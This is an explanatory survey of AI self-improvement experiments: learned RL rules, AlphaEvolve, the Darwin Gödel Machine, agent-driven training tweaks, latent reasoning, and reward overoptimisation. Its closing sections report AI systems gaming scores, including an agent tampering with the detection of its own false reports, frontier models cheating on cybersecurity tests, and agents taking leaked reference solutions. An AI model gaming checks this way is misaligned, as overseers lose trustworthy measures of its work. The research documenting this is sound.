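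*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a reader's summary, gives the detailed results. DeepMind optimised the first version of the rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. New agents trained with it averaged 13.86 over the middle half of their results on those games, where 1 is a human tester's score. No published rule designed by people had done as well, and Disco57 also needed less running time than MuZero. Tests on unfamiliar games are more informative, though, because the rule had been optimised on these 57.

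Disco57 beat the published methods on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and was competitive on Crafter, a survival game. It would have come third in a 2021 competition in the dungeon game NetHack, and it did not use the hand-made subtasks that designers often add. A second version, Disco103, learned from 103 environments. It was about as good as Disco57 on Atari and better on the other benchmarks. It reached human level on Crafter and came close to MuZero on the puzzle game Sokoban, although it had not trained on either game.

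The unnamed numbers often spiked shortly before a large reward, and they carried information about how unpredictable the agent's later actions would be. They also depended on different parts of the screen from the ones used to choose actions or predict reward. This is one of the clearer cases of an optimisation process finding useful quantities that no designer had specified, as critics of the outside-in view would expect.

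Discovering Disco57 took 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's AI chips, and discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 cores. That is a lot of computation for one experiment, but very little time compared with the decades people have spent on update rules. The best Atari rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, roughly as many as in three ordinary training runs on each game.

### A smaller test, and games that nobody designed

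Gaspard (2026), an independent researcher, has since tested the published rule, Disco103, under very different conditions. *GREMLIN* compared it with DQN, a rule DeepMind published in 2015, by training small networks for 4 million steps on six standard tasks, with lists of numbers as input. DeepMind's own Atari tests had used larger networks, images as input, and 200 million steps.

Gaspard also removed more of the human framing by generating games from random neural networks, whereas DiscoRL had learned from games that people designed. In each generated game, one network determined how the situation changed after each action, and two others determined the reward. A game stayed in the pool only if an ordinary learning algorithm could do better on it than simple repeated actions. The rule learned from sixteen of these games. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

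| Task | Untrained rule | Rule from random games | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

DQN, which is more than ten years old, beat Disco103 on four of the six tasks. The conditions were very different from DeepMind's, so this doesn't contradict its results, but it suggests that a learned rule works best in conditions like those it was learned in. Rules designed by humans have the same limitation, so a researcher choosing a method for a new problem still has to know which conditions apply.

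The rule learned from random games did better than the untrained one in all six human-designed tasks and in all twenty random games that Gaspard tried. So a system can learn something about how to learn without training on games designed by people. But on the six tasks, the rule never beat DQN, and it beat Disco103 only on Breakout. It had also trained on less than 1 per cent as many steps as Disco57, and Gaspard cannot tell whether the random games or the shorter training limited its performance.

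Whether these discoveries speed up later progress depends on how the finished rule is used. Agents trained with DiscoRL learn better, but people designed the discovery procedure, including the agents' architecture and the form of the updates, and finding a better rule does not change that procedure. The improvement from Disco57 to Disco103 came from people adding environments and chips, so each run produced a one-off gain. Oh and colleagues found that the rule improves with the number and variety of environments, so many more such gains may follow, at a pace set by computing power and the supply of good environments.

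### AlphaEvolve: evolving code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on ordinary program code, which engineers can read and put to use at once. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe it, a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The first version of the program can be very crude. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

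1. It takes one earlier program from a database to modify, and others as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the user has provided, and asks a language model for changes to the code.
3. It applies the changes and runs the scoring function, with cheap tests first so that bad programs drop out early.
4. It stores the new program and its score in the database.

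The database favours high scores but also preserves variety so the search doesn't get stuck refining a single idea. A fast Gemini model wrote most of the code suggestions, and a stronger one occasionally contributed better ones. A run needs thousands of suggestions, compared with millions for DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch. Scoring one program can take around 100 hours of computing.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, while the best general method of the previous 56 years needed 49. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent.

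### What a faster kernel is worth

The result most directly relevant to AI progress is the speed-up of a kernel, a small program that runs one operation very efficiently on a chip. Training Gemini involves huge numbers of matrix multiplications. The kernel splits each one into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. Engineers had written a rule for choosing the size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule by timing candidates on real chips, with half of the matrix shapes held back to test the rule on new ones. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average, which shortened Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

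Forethought estimates that software efficiency doubles about every six months. At that pace, a 1 per cent saving in training time equals between two and three days of normal progress. More work on the same kernel could not have added much. Since making it 23 per cent faster saved only 1 per cent overall, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of training time. Eliminating that time entirely would have been equivalent to about two weeks of progress.

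The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues say that optimising a kernel went from several months of engineering to days of automated experiments, although Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the original time as "weeks". Either way the speed-up is large, but it applies to only one task, so the time taken by the rest of AI research limits the overall gain.

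A Gemini model helped to find the improvement, and Gemini models now train faster because of it. AlphaEvolve also does better with a stronger model. But doubling effective training compute adds four and a half points to a model's score on the Epoch index. At that rate, 1 per cent more compute adds less than a tenth of a point. That is too little to noticeably improve the next search, so there is no evidence here of a loop in which each improvement leads to a larger one.

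Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that the system has become a regular tool for designing the company's AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing cached data, a job that had taken months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That gain was much larger than the 1 per cent reduction in Gemini's training time, probably because engineers had already done more to optimise Gemini's training. The update does not mention any further reduction for Gemini, so it does not show whether such gains have continued.

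### Where people remain in AlphaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues have people define the "what" and AlphaEvolve work out the "how". *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that defining the "what" was difficult for experts using the system for mathematics, who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. Much of the human effort had moved from writing the algorithm to specifying how solutions are scored.

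Human knowledge also enters through the language model. Older genetic programming changed programs using rules that people wrote, whereas AlphaEvolve uses what Gemini has learned from human text and code. The approach depends on this knowledge because random edits to hundreds of lines of code would almost never produce a working program.

DeepMind tested how much several parts of the system contribute by removing them one at a time. Results got clearly worse for the same computing budget when:

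- every attempt started from the original program, with no evolution
- the prompt left out background on the problem
- only a small language model wrote the code

The second of these comes close to testing the claim directly, because people supplied much of the background and removing it slowed the search. In the matrix multiplication work, DeepMind's researchers also got better results for some sizes by putting their own ideas into the starting program. Both findings come from searches of limited length, so they don't show whether a much longer search would eventually do better without the help.

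### The Darwin Gödel Machine

AlphaEvolve changes the programs users give it but not its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, does change its own code. It keeps Schmidhuber's goal of a program that rewrites itself, but instead of requiring a proof, it requires new versions to perform well in tests, much as variants in biological evolution have to survive.

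It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit software. The agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. The loop then runs 80 times:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. Agents with high scores are more likely to be picked, and so are those with few descendants, but every agent has some chance.
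2. The parent examines records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 tasks, then 50 more if it can still edit code, then a further 140 if it is among the best so far.
5. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

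On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14 to 38 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full set. A smaller gain on the full set is to be expected, because the agent was picked as the best of many on a few tasks, and its score on those tasks was partly luck.

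The improvements were sensible but familiar. The system learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of all of it, to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best, and to take earlier attempts into account. The resulting agent roughly matched the best human-designed open-source agent that the SWE-bench team had checked, but did worse than the best commercial ones. A run took about two weeks and, according to Zhang and colleagues, incurred considerable fees for using the language models.

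The changes also carried over to conditions outside the search.

| Test | Original agent (%) | Improved agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, using the model from the search | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, using OpenAI's o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| SWE-bench, using the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2 | 28.9 |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0 | 24.5 |

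The newer Claude model did no better than its predecessor inside the original agent, but much better inside the improved one. This is a reason not to assume that gains from better models and gains from better surrounding code simply add up. The result in the last row is much weaker, which suggests that some of what the system learned on Polyglot was specific to that benchmark.

### Did the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains feed the next round?

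Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes, so the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same while its descendants got better at programming tasks. This version improved at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving. In another version they removed the archive, so that each agent could only modify the latest one. It also did worse than the full system, because one bad change made all later ones harder. Two of the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

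The first comparison is the most direct evidence among these experiments that one gain can help produce the next, but it is weaker evidence that the loop keeps going. The original agent was deliberately basic and had to replace a whole file to change one line, so it may have programmed poorly for that reason. A single early improvement in editing could account for much of the difference. A run that froze the agent writing the changes at the halfway point, after it had acquired decent tools, would test whether later improvements still mattered. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether a longer run would bring further gains.

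Much of the system stayed fixed. The language model did not change during the search, and Zhang and colleagues say that its ability limits the whole system. They would like future versions to rewrite the scripts that train the model, but this would take far more computing power. The system also could not alter the procedure for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, which people had written. The score came from programming benchmarks, on the assumption that an agent better at programming tasks is also better at reprogramming itself.

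That assumption can fail if the score is easy to manipulate. In a side project, Zhang and colleagues tried using the system to reduce hallucination, where an agent reports things that never happened, such as running a test. One agent raised its score by interfering with the detection of false reports, without solving the problem. People spotted this by reading the record of changes.

Later systems loosen some of the restrictions. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* singles out Hyperagents (2026) and the slightly older Gödel Agent for letting the system edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two others. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs rather than by its own score. This suits self-improvement better, since the agent that solves the most tasks may not produce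 the best successors. Live-SWE-Agent builds new tools for itself while working on a problem, which avoids a long separate search. Like the original, both focus on the code around a language model.

### Agents that improve training code overnight

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, tried using AI agents to improve training code. His program, autoresearch, gives an agent the code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and measures its validation loss, which is the model's error in predicting text it was not trained on. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it discards the change. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night.

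Karpathy let an AI agent work for about two days on nanochat, a small model that he had already tuned himself. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried roughly 700 changes to a 12-layer version and found about 20 that helped. These improvements were additive and carried over to a 24-layer version, where the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

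This is an 11 per cent reduction in training time. By the conversion used for AlphaEvolve, two days of searching produced about a month of ordinary progress in software efficiency. The agent probably could not sustain this rate, which would double efficiency every twelve days instead of every six months. Nanochat is one person's project, and companies have spent far more effort on the code for their largest models, as the 1 per cent gain for Gemini suggests. The agent also presumably found the easiest improvements first, leaving harder ones for the next two days.

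Testing on 24 layers as well as 12 is useful, because changes that help a small model often do nothing for a larger one. But the 24-layer model trained in under two hours, while leading models take weeks or months, so the changes remain untested at much larger scales.

Some gains may depend on the experiments being short. In *Auto-research*, the newsletter writer adlrocha describes a ten-and-a-half-hour session that improved the model's score by 2.82 per cent. The largest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment of its weights. Smaller batches allow more adjustments in a five-minute experiment, but this advantage could disappear in a long run. The five-minute limit also ties the results to one type of chip, because a faster chip would process more text in that time and a different design might then work better. Another change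 from the session looks more general. The agent found that a group of weights lacked a standard safeguard against overfitting, an omission that skilled people had missed for months.

The agent that made all the changes was a much stronger commercial model, trained on human text, not the model being improved. It was no better at research after the two days than before, so the result is another one-off gain, even though it came quickly. If a company used its own best model to improve the training of the next one, the improved model could become the agent for the next round, but the company would have to run experiments whose results apply to models of that size.

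Karpathy thinks this is a matter of engineering. In remarks quoted by Fortune (2026), he proposes having a "swarm" of agents tune small models together and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger scales, with people contributing only if they want to. His own version followed a single path, keeping only the current best program, so it lacked the archive that helped the Darwin Gödel Machine recover from bad changes. Many agents working in parallel would fix that and make early experiments cheaper and more plentiful, but each promotion to a larger scale would still need a longer and more expensive training run than the last. How much the swarm speeds up frontier research therefore depends on how many ideas still work after each promotion, and the only available figure covers a single doubling in depth.

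## Experiments with reasoning that is not in human language

The coding agents that improved themselves or other programs relied on language models, which do their extended reasoning in words. Even R1-Zero, which began mixing English and Chinese, wrote out every step. Some researchers have tried to remove this constraint too, by having models reason in their internal vectors of numbers.

### The word bottleneck

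A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the model passes vectors up through a stack of layers. It uses the vector that leaves the top layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. Only the chosen token is fed back into the bottom of the stack to start work on the next one.

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and vectors of 5,280 numbers. A choice among 65,536 tokens carries at most 16 bits, since 2^16 is 65,536. At 16 bits per number, the vector takes up 5,280 × 16 = 84,480 bits. Reducing the vector to a token at each step therefore nominally keeps at most 1/5,280 of the information.

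The real loss is much smaller, because many of the numbers in a vector rise and fall together, tiny differences in their values rarely change the output, and later layers can use only the information they have been trained to use. The model also carries information between steps by storing the vectors from earlier tokens, and each layer can use the ones that the layer below produced. But a result that first appears near the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a token. So the bottleneck limits how many stages of processing can build on one another more than it limits how much information the model retains.

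*Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) argues that picking a token commits the model to a single path, which allows precise calculation but makes an early mistake hard to recover from. If that is right, reasoning in vectors instead of tokens should help most with problems that require search and least with arithmetic.

### Coconut: putting the vector back in

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, tried the most direct way round the bottleneck. Their method, Coconut, takes the vector from the top layer and feeds it in at the bottom in place of a token. Training goes in stages:

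1. The model learns from questions with written solutions, in the usual way.
2. One or two vectors replace the first written step of each solution, and the model learns to predict the rest of the text.
3. Vectors replace the second step, then the third, until only the answer is in words.

Nothing in this training pushes a vector to resemble the step it replaced. It only has to make the remaining text easier to predict.

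Hao and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 with school-level word problems from GSM8K and logic puzzles from a set called ProsQA. Each puzzle lists made-up facts, such as "every grimpus is a rorpus". Many chains of these facts are dead ends, and the model has to find one that leads to the right conclusion. In the table, steps are the tokens or vectors that the model produces one after another.

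| Method | GSM8K correct (%) | Steps | ProsQA correct (%) | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 25.0 | 77.5 | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 8.2 | 97.0 | 14.2 |
| Same stages, filler tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 2.2 | 96.6 | 8.2 |
| Same stages, nothing in place of the words | 21.6 | 2.3 | 95.5 | 8.2 |
| Vectors without the stages | 14.4 | 8.2 | 76.1 | 14.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 2.2 | 76.7 | 8.2 |

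On GSM8K, Coconut got about 80 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning in a third of the steps. On ProsQA it was far more accurate and also shorter. Hao and colleagues attribute the ProsQA result to search. When they interrupted the model after its first vector and made it continue in words, it spread its probability over several branches of the puzzle, whereas a model that writes its steps would have had to commit to one earlier. In one case the leading branch had a probability of 0.33 after the first vector, but after a second vector the model put 0.87 on a concept from a different branch.

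The filler tokens weaken this explanation. They are all identical and carry no information from one step to the next, yet the model did almost as well on ProsQA with them as with vectors, and nearly as well with neither. Most of the lead over written reasoning must therefore have come from the staged training. On GSM8K, the model scored about ten points higher with vectors than with filler, but still lower than with written reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues more broadly that latent methods often change the amount of computation along with the form of the reasoning, so it is hard to tell which made the difference.

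### Recurrent depth: repeating the layers

Geiping and colleagues built a model that still writes in words but can do more computation before each one. The model has 3.5 billion weights, with two layers that encode the text, a block of four layers that it can repeat, and two layers that choose a token. The block starts from a random vector and receives the encoded text again on every pass, which keeps the repetition stable. With 32 passes, the model is 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers deep, although it stores only eight. The number of passes varied at random during training, averaging about 32, so that the finished model could run with fewer or more passes.

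More passes improved the model's accuracy. On the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, it rose from 23.0 per cent with 4 passes to 38.2 per cent with 32. On GSM8K, where the model also wrote out its steps, it solved none of the problems with one pass and 42.1 per cent with 32. On the ARC questions, the model stopped improving after 8 to 12 passes if it saw no worked examples, but after about 32 if it saw 25 or more.

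These results are weak evidence that looping is efficient. Geiping and colleagues also trained a version that used the block only once, and at the same point in training it solved 2.2 per cent of the GSM8K problems, compared with 10.2 per cent for the looped model. But the looped model had used roughly nine times as much computation, about as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion weights would need. Its full training, on 0.8 trillion tokens, took nearly as much computation as that of OLMo-2, an ordinary open model with 7 billion weights trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo-2 solved 66 per cent of the problems. It had better training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping, but it gives no sign that looping saved computation.

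### Larger models in 2026

Purely latent reasoning has not yet clearly outperformed written reasoning when both use equal resources. It has come close on school mathematics, and some newer methods are much faster, though how they compare depends on whether one measures time or computation.

Looped models run the same block of layers more than once. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 small models that used a block once, twice, four or eight times, and measured how well each predicted text for a given amount of training computation. Repeating a block r times multiplied its effective size by r^0.46, so four passes were worth about 1.9 different blocks. A looped model with 410 million weights performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much computation to train as one with a billion. A further run with about 20 times more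 computation than the largest of the 116 showed the same gap.

Predicting text is different from reasoning, and Schwethelm and colleagues note that looped models matched or outperformed ordinary ones on reasoning tests in earlier comparisons at equal computation. The design can also be improved by adding parallel channels between the passes, which raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.65, though it would have to reach 1 to break even.

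In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a gain at larger scale. Their model, Loopie, has 20 billion weights and runs each layer twice before going on to the next. They compared it with an ordinary model of 30 billion weights, giving both the same hardware, data and training time. Loopie was behind at first, overtook the ordinary model after about 600 billion tokens, and stayed ahead until the comparison ended at 800 billion. However, they estimate that Loopie did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic. It finished in the same time because it stores fewer layers, which frees memory and lets the chips work in larger batches. This saves money for anyone who pays for hardware by the hour, but the saving comes from better use of the hardware. The gains shrank rapidly beyond two passes, and the finished model still writes out its reasoning.

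Earlier methods that replaced the written steps altogether fell further behind written reasoning as models grew. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) largely closed this gap with a method called LOTUS. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, and the middle row shows the stronger of the two earlier methods that they tested at all three model sizes.

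| Method | GPT-2, 0.12 billion weights (%) | Llama, 1 billion (%) | Llama, 3 billion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.7 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Earlier latent method | 42.6 | 56.1 | 62.3 |
| LOTUS | 44.1 | 57.3 | 70.0 |

LOTUS puts 150 blank positions after the question, 25 for each of up to six reasoning steps, and runs the whole model over all of them in parallel, six times. This reasoning took 133 milliseconds, compared with 339 for reasoning written in compact formulas. Reasoning written in full sentences was as accurate as LOTUS but took 6.9 times as long.

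LOTUS is faster because it works on all the steps at once, not because it packs more into each vector. It uses 150 positions, while the written solutions to GSM8K problems in the Coconut experiment took about 25 tokens. It runs six rounds over those positions, or about 900 vector passes per problem, so it also does far more arithmetic. Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time, when a chip has plenty of spare capacity for parallel work. A company serving thousands of users at once has less spare capacity, so the advantage might shrink or vanish.

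Other methods also save much time with a slight loss of accuracy. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) reports a method that keeps 97 per cent of the accuracy of written reasoning at 3.9 times the speed, again with one question at a time. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender system in which 10 latent tokens replaced about 2,840 tokens of written reasoning. This cut the response time by 71 per cent and left the recommendations about as good. The task evidently did not need most of the written reasoning, but it is easier than mathematics in that no single wrong step ruins the answer.

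The one clear gain in accuracy comes from a method that combines reasoning in vectors with reasoning in words. *LaTER* (2026) lets a model explore in vectors for a limited time, then has it check the result and write the answer in words. The model scored 80.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, ten points above ordinary written reasoning, with a third fewer tokens. It also trained on specially shortened solutions, which may account for part of the gain. Still, combining the two makes sense if vectors are better for exploring and words for exact checking.

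Even if savings of this size held up in the strongest models, they would count as a one-off gain in the growth models.

### What models lose without words

Training on written reasoning is efficient because the correct text is known in advance, so a model can practise predicting every token of a solution at the same time. Coconut has to compute its vectors in order because each depends on the one before it. A solution with six vectors therefore needs seven passes in sequence, which Hao and colleagues found hard to run in parallel. LOTUS avoids the long sequence, but training still has to work back through all six of its rounds.

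Looping also makes training fragile. The first large run by Geiping and colleagues stalled because repeated passes made the vectors for all the tokens in a text nearly identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the loop, and 32 passes were no better than one. The third run, with a changed design and a much lower learning rate, worked. Even a trained model may not benefit from more passes than it used in training. LOTUS scored slightly lower with seven rounds than with the six used in training, and *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the scaling of looped models as unreliable. Extra passes can also use more memory because, according to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), standard software stores a separate set of vectors for each pass. However, Geiping and colleagues found that their model could reuse the same few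 sets without doing worse in conversation.

A larger problem is that people have written many solutions in words and none in vectors, so a model has no examples of good latent reasoning to copy. Hao and colleagues hoped that Coconut would discover useful vectors from questions and answers alone, but without staged training it did no better than a model that answered immediately. LOTUS's accuracy fell from 70.0 to 63.3 per cent without written steps as training targets. With them, its vectors are largely a translation of the written solution, and Fan and colleagues could decode 71 per cent of the expected tokens from them at the first guess. The most accurate latent reasoning so far is therefore also among the least free of human framing. The recurrent-depth model avoids the shortage of examples by learning from ordinary text, but this means it still relies on words.

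Human overseers would also lose the written steps that now help them check what a model is doing.

### Chess ideas from outside human play

None of these experiments shows whether a system's vectors contain ideas that people don't already have. AlphaZero is a better test because it learned chess without human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that many human chess concepts could be decoded from its network after training, although it was never rewarded for thinking like a person.

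Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for the rest. They took positions in which AlphaZero's search preferred one line of play to another, and calculated a direction in the network's internal space that scored higher at every point along the preferred line. Each such direction was a candidate concept. They then applied two filters:

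- A concept had to be teachable. An earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero trained on a few positions that illustrated it, and had to improve on others that it had not seen.
- It had to be new. Schut and colleagues compared the internal patterns that AlphaZero's own games produce with those that grandmasters' games produce, and kept a concept only if the first set described it better.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions before trying new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, by one to five puzzles. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts and fell on 2.

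In one concept, a bishop move provokes the opponent into moving a pawn, which creates a small weakness that makes it worthwhile to give up the queen a few moves later. The bishop move looks like a waste of time because the bishop soon has to retreat. Chess players know each of these elements, but the grandmasters found the combination "not natural", though useful.

This is direct evidence that optimisation finds ideas outside human framing, and that people can learn some of them. The evidence for learning is weaker than the evidence for discovery. The study had only four grandmasters and no control group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The teachability filter also removed more than 97 per cent of the candidate concepts, so the grandmasters saw only those chosen because another learner could pick them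 up.

The study measures the novelty of AlphaZero's ideas. It doesn't show that they made AlphaZero improve faster, or that human games would have kept it from finding them. Its only result about speed concerns how quickly the weaker version of AlphaZero could learn ideas that a stronger player had already found. Learning them from a small set of well-chosen positions was far quicker than rediscovering them through self-play, which would have taken between 10,000 and 250,000 more rounds of training.

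## Experiments on flawed and exact scores

AlphaZero could keep ideas that grandmasters found unnatural because those ideas won games, and the rules of chess define a win exactly. Most work has no test that reliable. A system may do without human examples, human-designed learning methods and human language, but it still needs a score, and optimisation tends to exploit any errors in that score.

### Goodhart's law

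Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) discusses several ways this can happen in AI systems, two of which matter most here.

A high score is partly luck. If a score equals true quality plus random error, and quality and error vary equally, then an answer that scores two points above average is typically only one point better than average in true quality. Choosing by the score still helps, but half as much as it appears to.

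The other kind of flaw does more damage, and involves answers unlike any used to build the score. Suppose longer answers were better in every example that people judged. A program that learned from those examples may reward length without limit, and a system that maximises that reward will keep writing longer answers even after the extra length stops improving them.

### The overoptimisation curve

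To measure the effect, Gao and colleagues needed to know the true quality of many answers, but human judges would have cost too much. They instead used a language model with 6 billion weights and treated its ratings as the truth. They then trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 comparisons to predict which of two answers the larger model would rate higher. One of these smaller models served as the score.

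The simplest way to optimise is to have a system write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that true quality then follows this curve:

true quality = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The variable d measures how far the selection moves the system from its original behaviour. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how quickly errors in the score reduce that improvement. Quality is the number of standard deviations above the system's average original answer. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

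| Answers to choose from | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The learned score keeps rising down the table, roughly in proportion to d. A developer who saw only that score would think the last row was the best result, although its answers are no better than the original ones.

Quality peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. Halving β therefore doubles both the useful amount of optimisation and the gain from it. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the scoring model got larger. Gao and colleagues chose the curve from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held for up to 60,000.

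One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of ten answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of a hundred was a remark about tornadoes, which scored almost four times as high. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was a pothole, which the 6-billion-weight judge rated above the sponge, so the decline is clear only in averages over many questions.

Reinforcement learning produces a similar rise and fall, but its formula has ln d in place of d inside the brackets. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this second curve also fits results from methods that learn from preferences without a separate scoring model.

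When Gao and colleagues made the system that writes the answers five times larger, its answers started out better but improved less, and their quality peaked at almost the same d. They compared only two sizes, but the result suggests that a more capable system can't be optimised any further against the same score before quality starts to fall. A self-improvement loop that improved the system but not the score would soon stop producing real gains.

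Developers can push the peak further out by collecting new judgements and retraining the scoring model as the system changes. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final quality. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two, and every round needs new judgements.

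The number of judgements also limits the gain from optimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives that the gain over the original system grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the score and K, which equals d², is the amount of optimisation. Once K passes ln M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 41 per cent, and doubling the gain achievable with a thousand would take a trillion. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. Real answers don't meet this assumption, but the formula still fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very closely.

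A score learned from human judgement can improve a system considerably, but with steeply diminishing returns. This supports Silver and Sutton's view that human ratings limit what an agent can learn. But removing the human judge would not necessarily help, because the replacement may be worse.

### Score gaming in current models

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan, 2026) presents a task in which researchers can measure how far a score has drifted from the truth, which is impossible in most real tasks. A language model had to cite the reasons for decisions under access-control policies. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could list every minimal set of reasons that justified a decision and measure exactly how faithful an explanation was.

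Arunkumar and colleagues then trained the model on weakened versions of this exact score. One version checked whether the cited reasons were sufficient, and the model learned to pad its explanations with extra ones. The weakened score ended at 0.940, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With 96 test cases, the size of that fall is uncertain. Another version checked only outcomes, and the model soon reached the maximum score and learned nothing more from it. The researchers could predict which kind of failure a run would produce by auditing the score beforehand and running a short pilot.

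Frontier models also game scores, much like an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments that interfered with the detection of its false reports. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five frontier models the UK's AI Security Institute tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at benchmark tasks to see how the agents succeeded. They counted an attempt as gaming only if the record showed a definite trick, an intention to use it and an effect on the grade. The most common trick was finding the reference solution in the history of changes stored with the code. These are the figures for SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems.

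| Model | Passed tasks compared | With confirmed gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11 |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Gaming can badly distort a measurement of capability growth. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, passes without confirmed gaming rose from 13 to 32 in this comparison, even though total passes fell from 49 to 36. Gaming can also exaggerate growth, and part of an apparent gain among the earlier models may have come from getting better at finding leaked answers. Luo and colleagues warn that the models ran under different conditions, including different access to the change history, so the rates don't measure a fixed property of each model.

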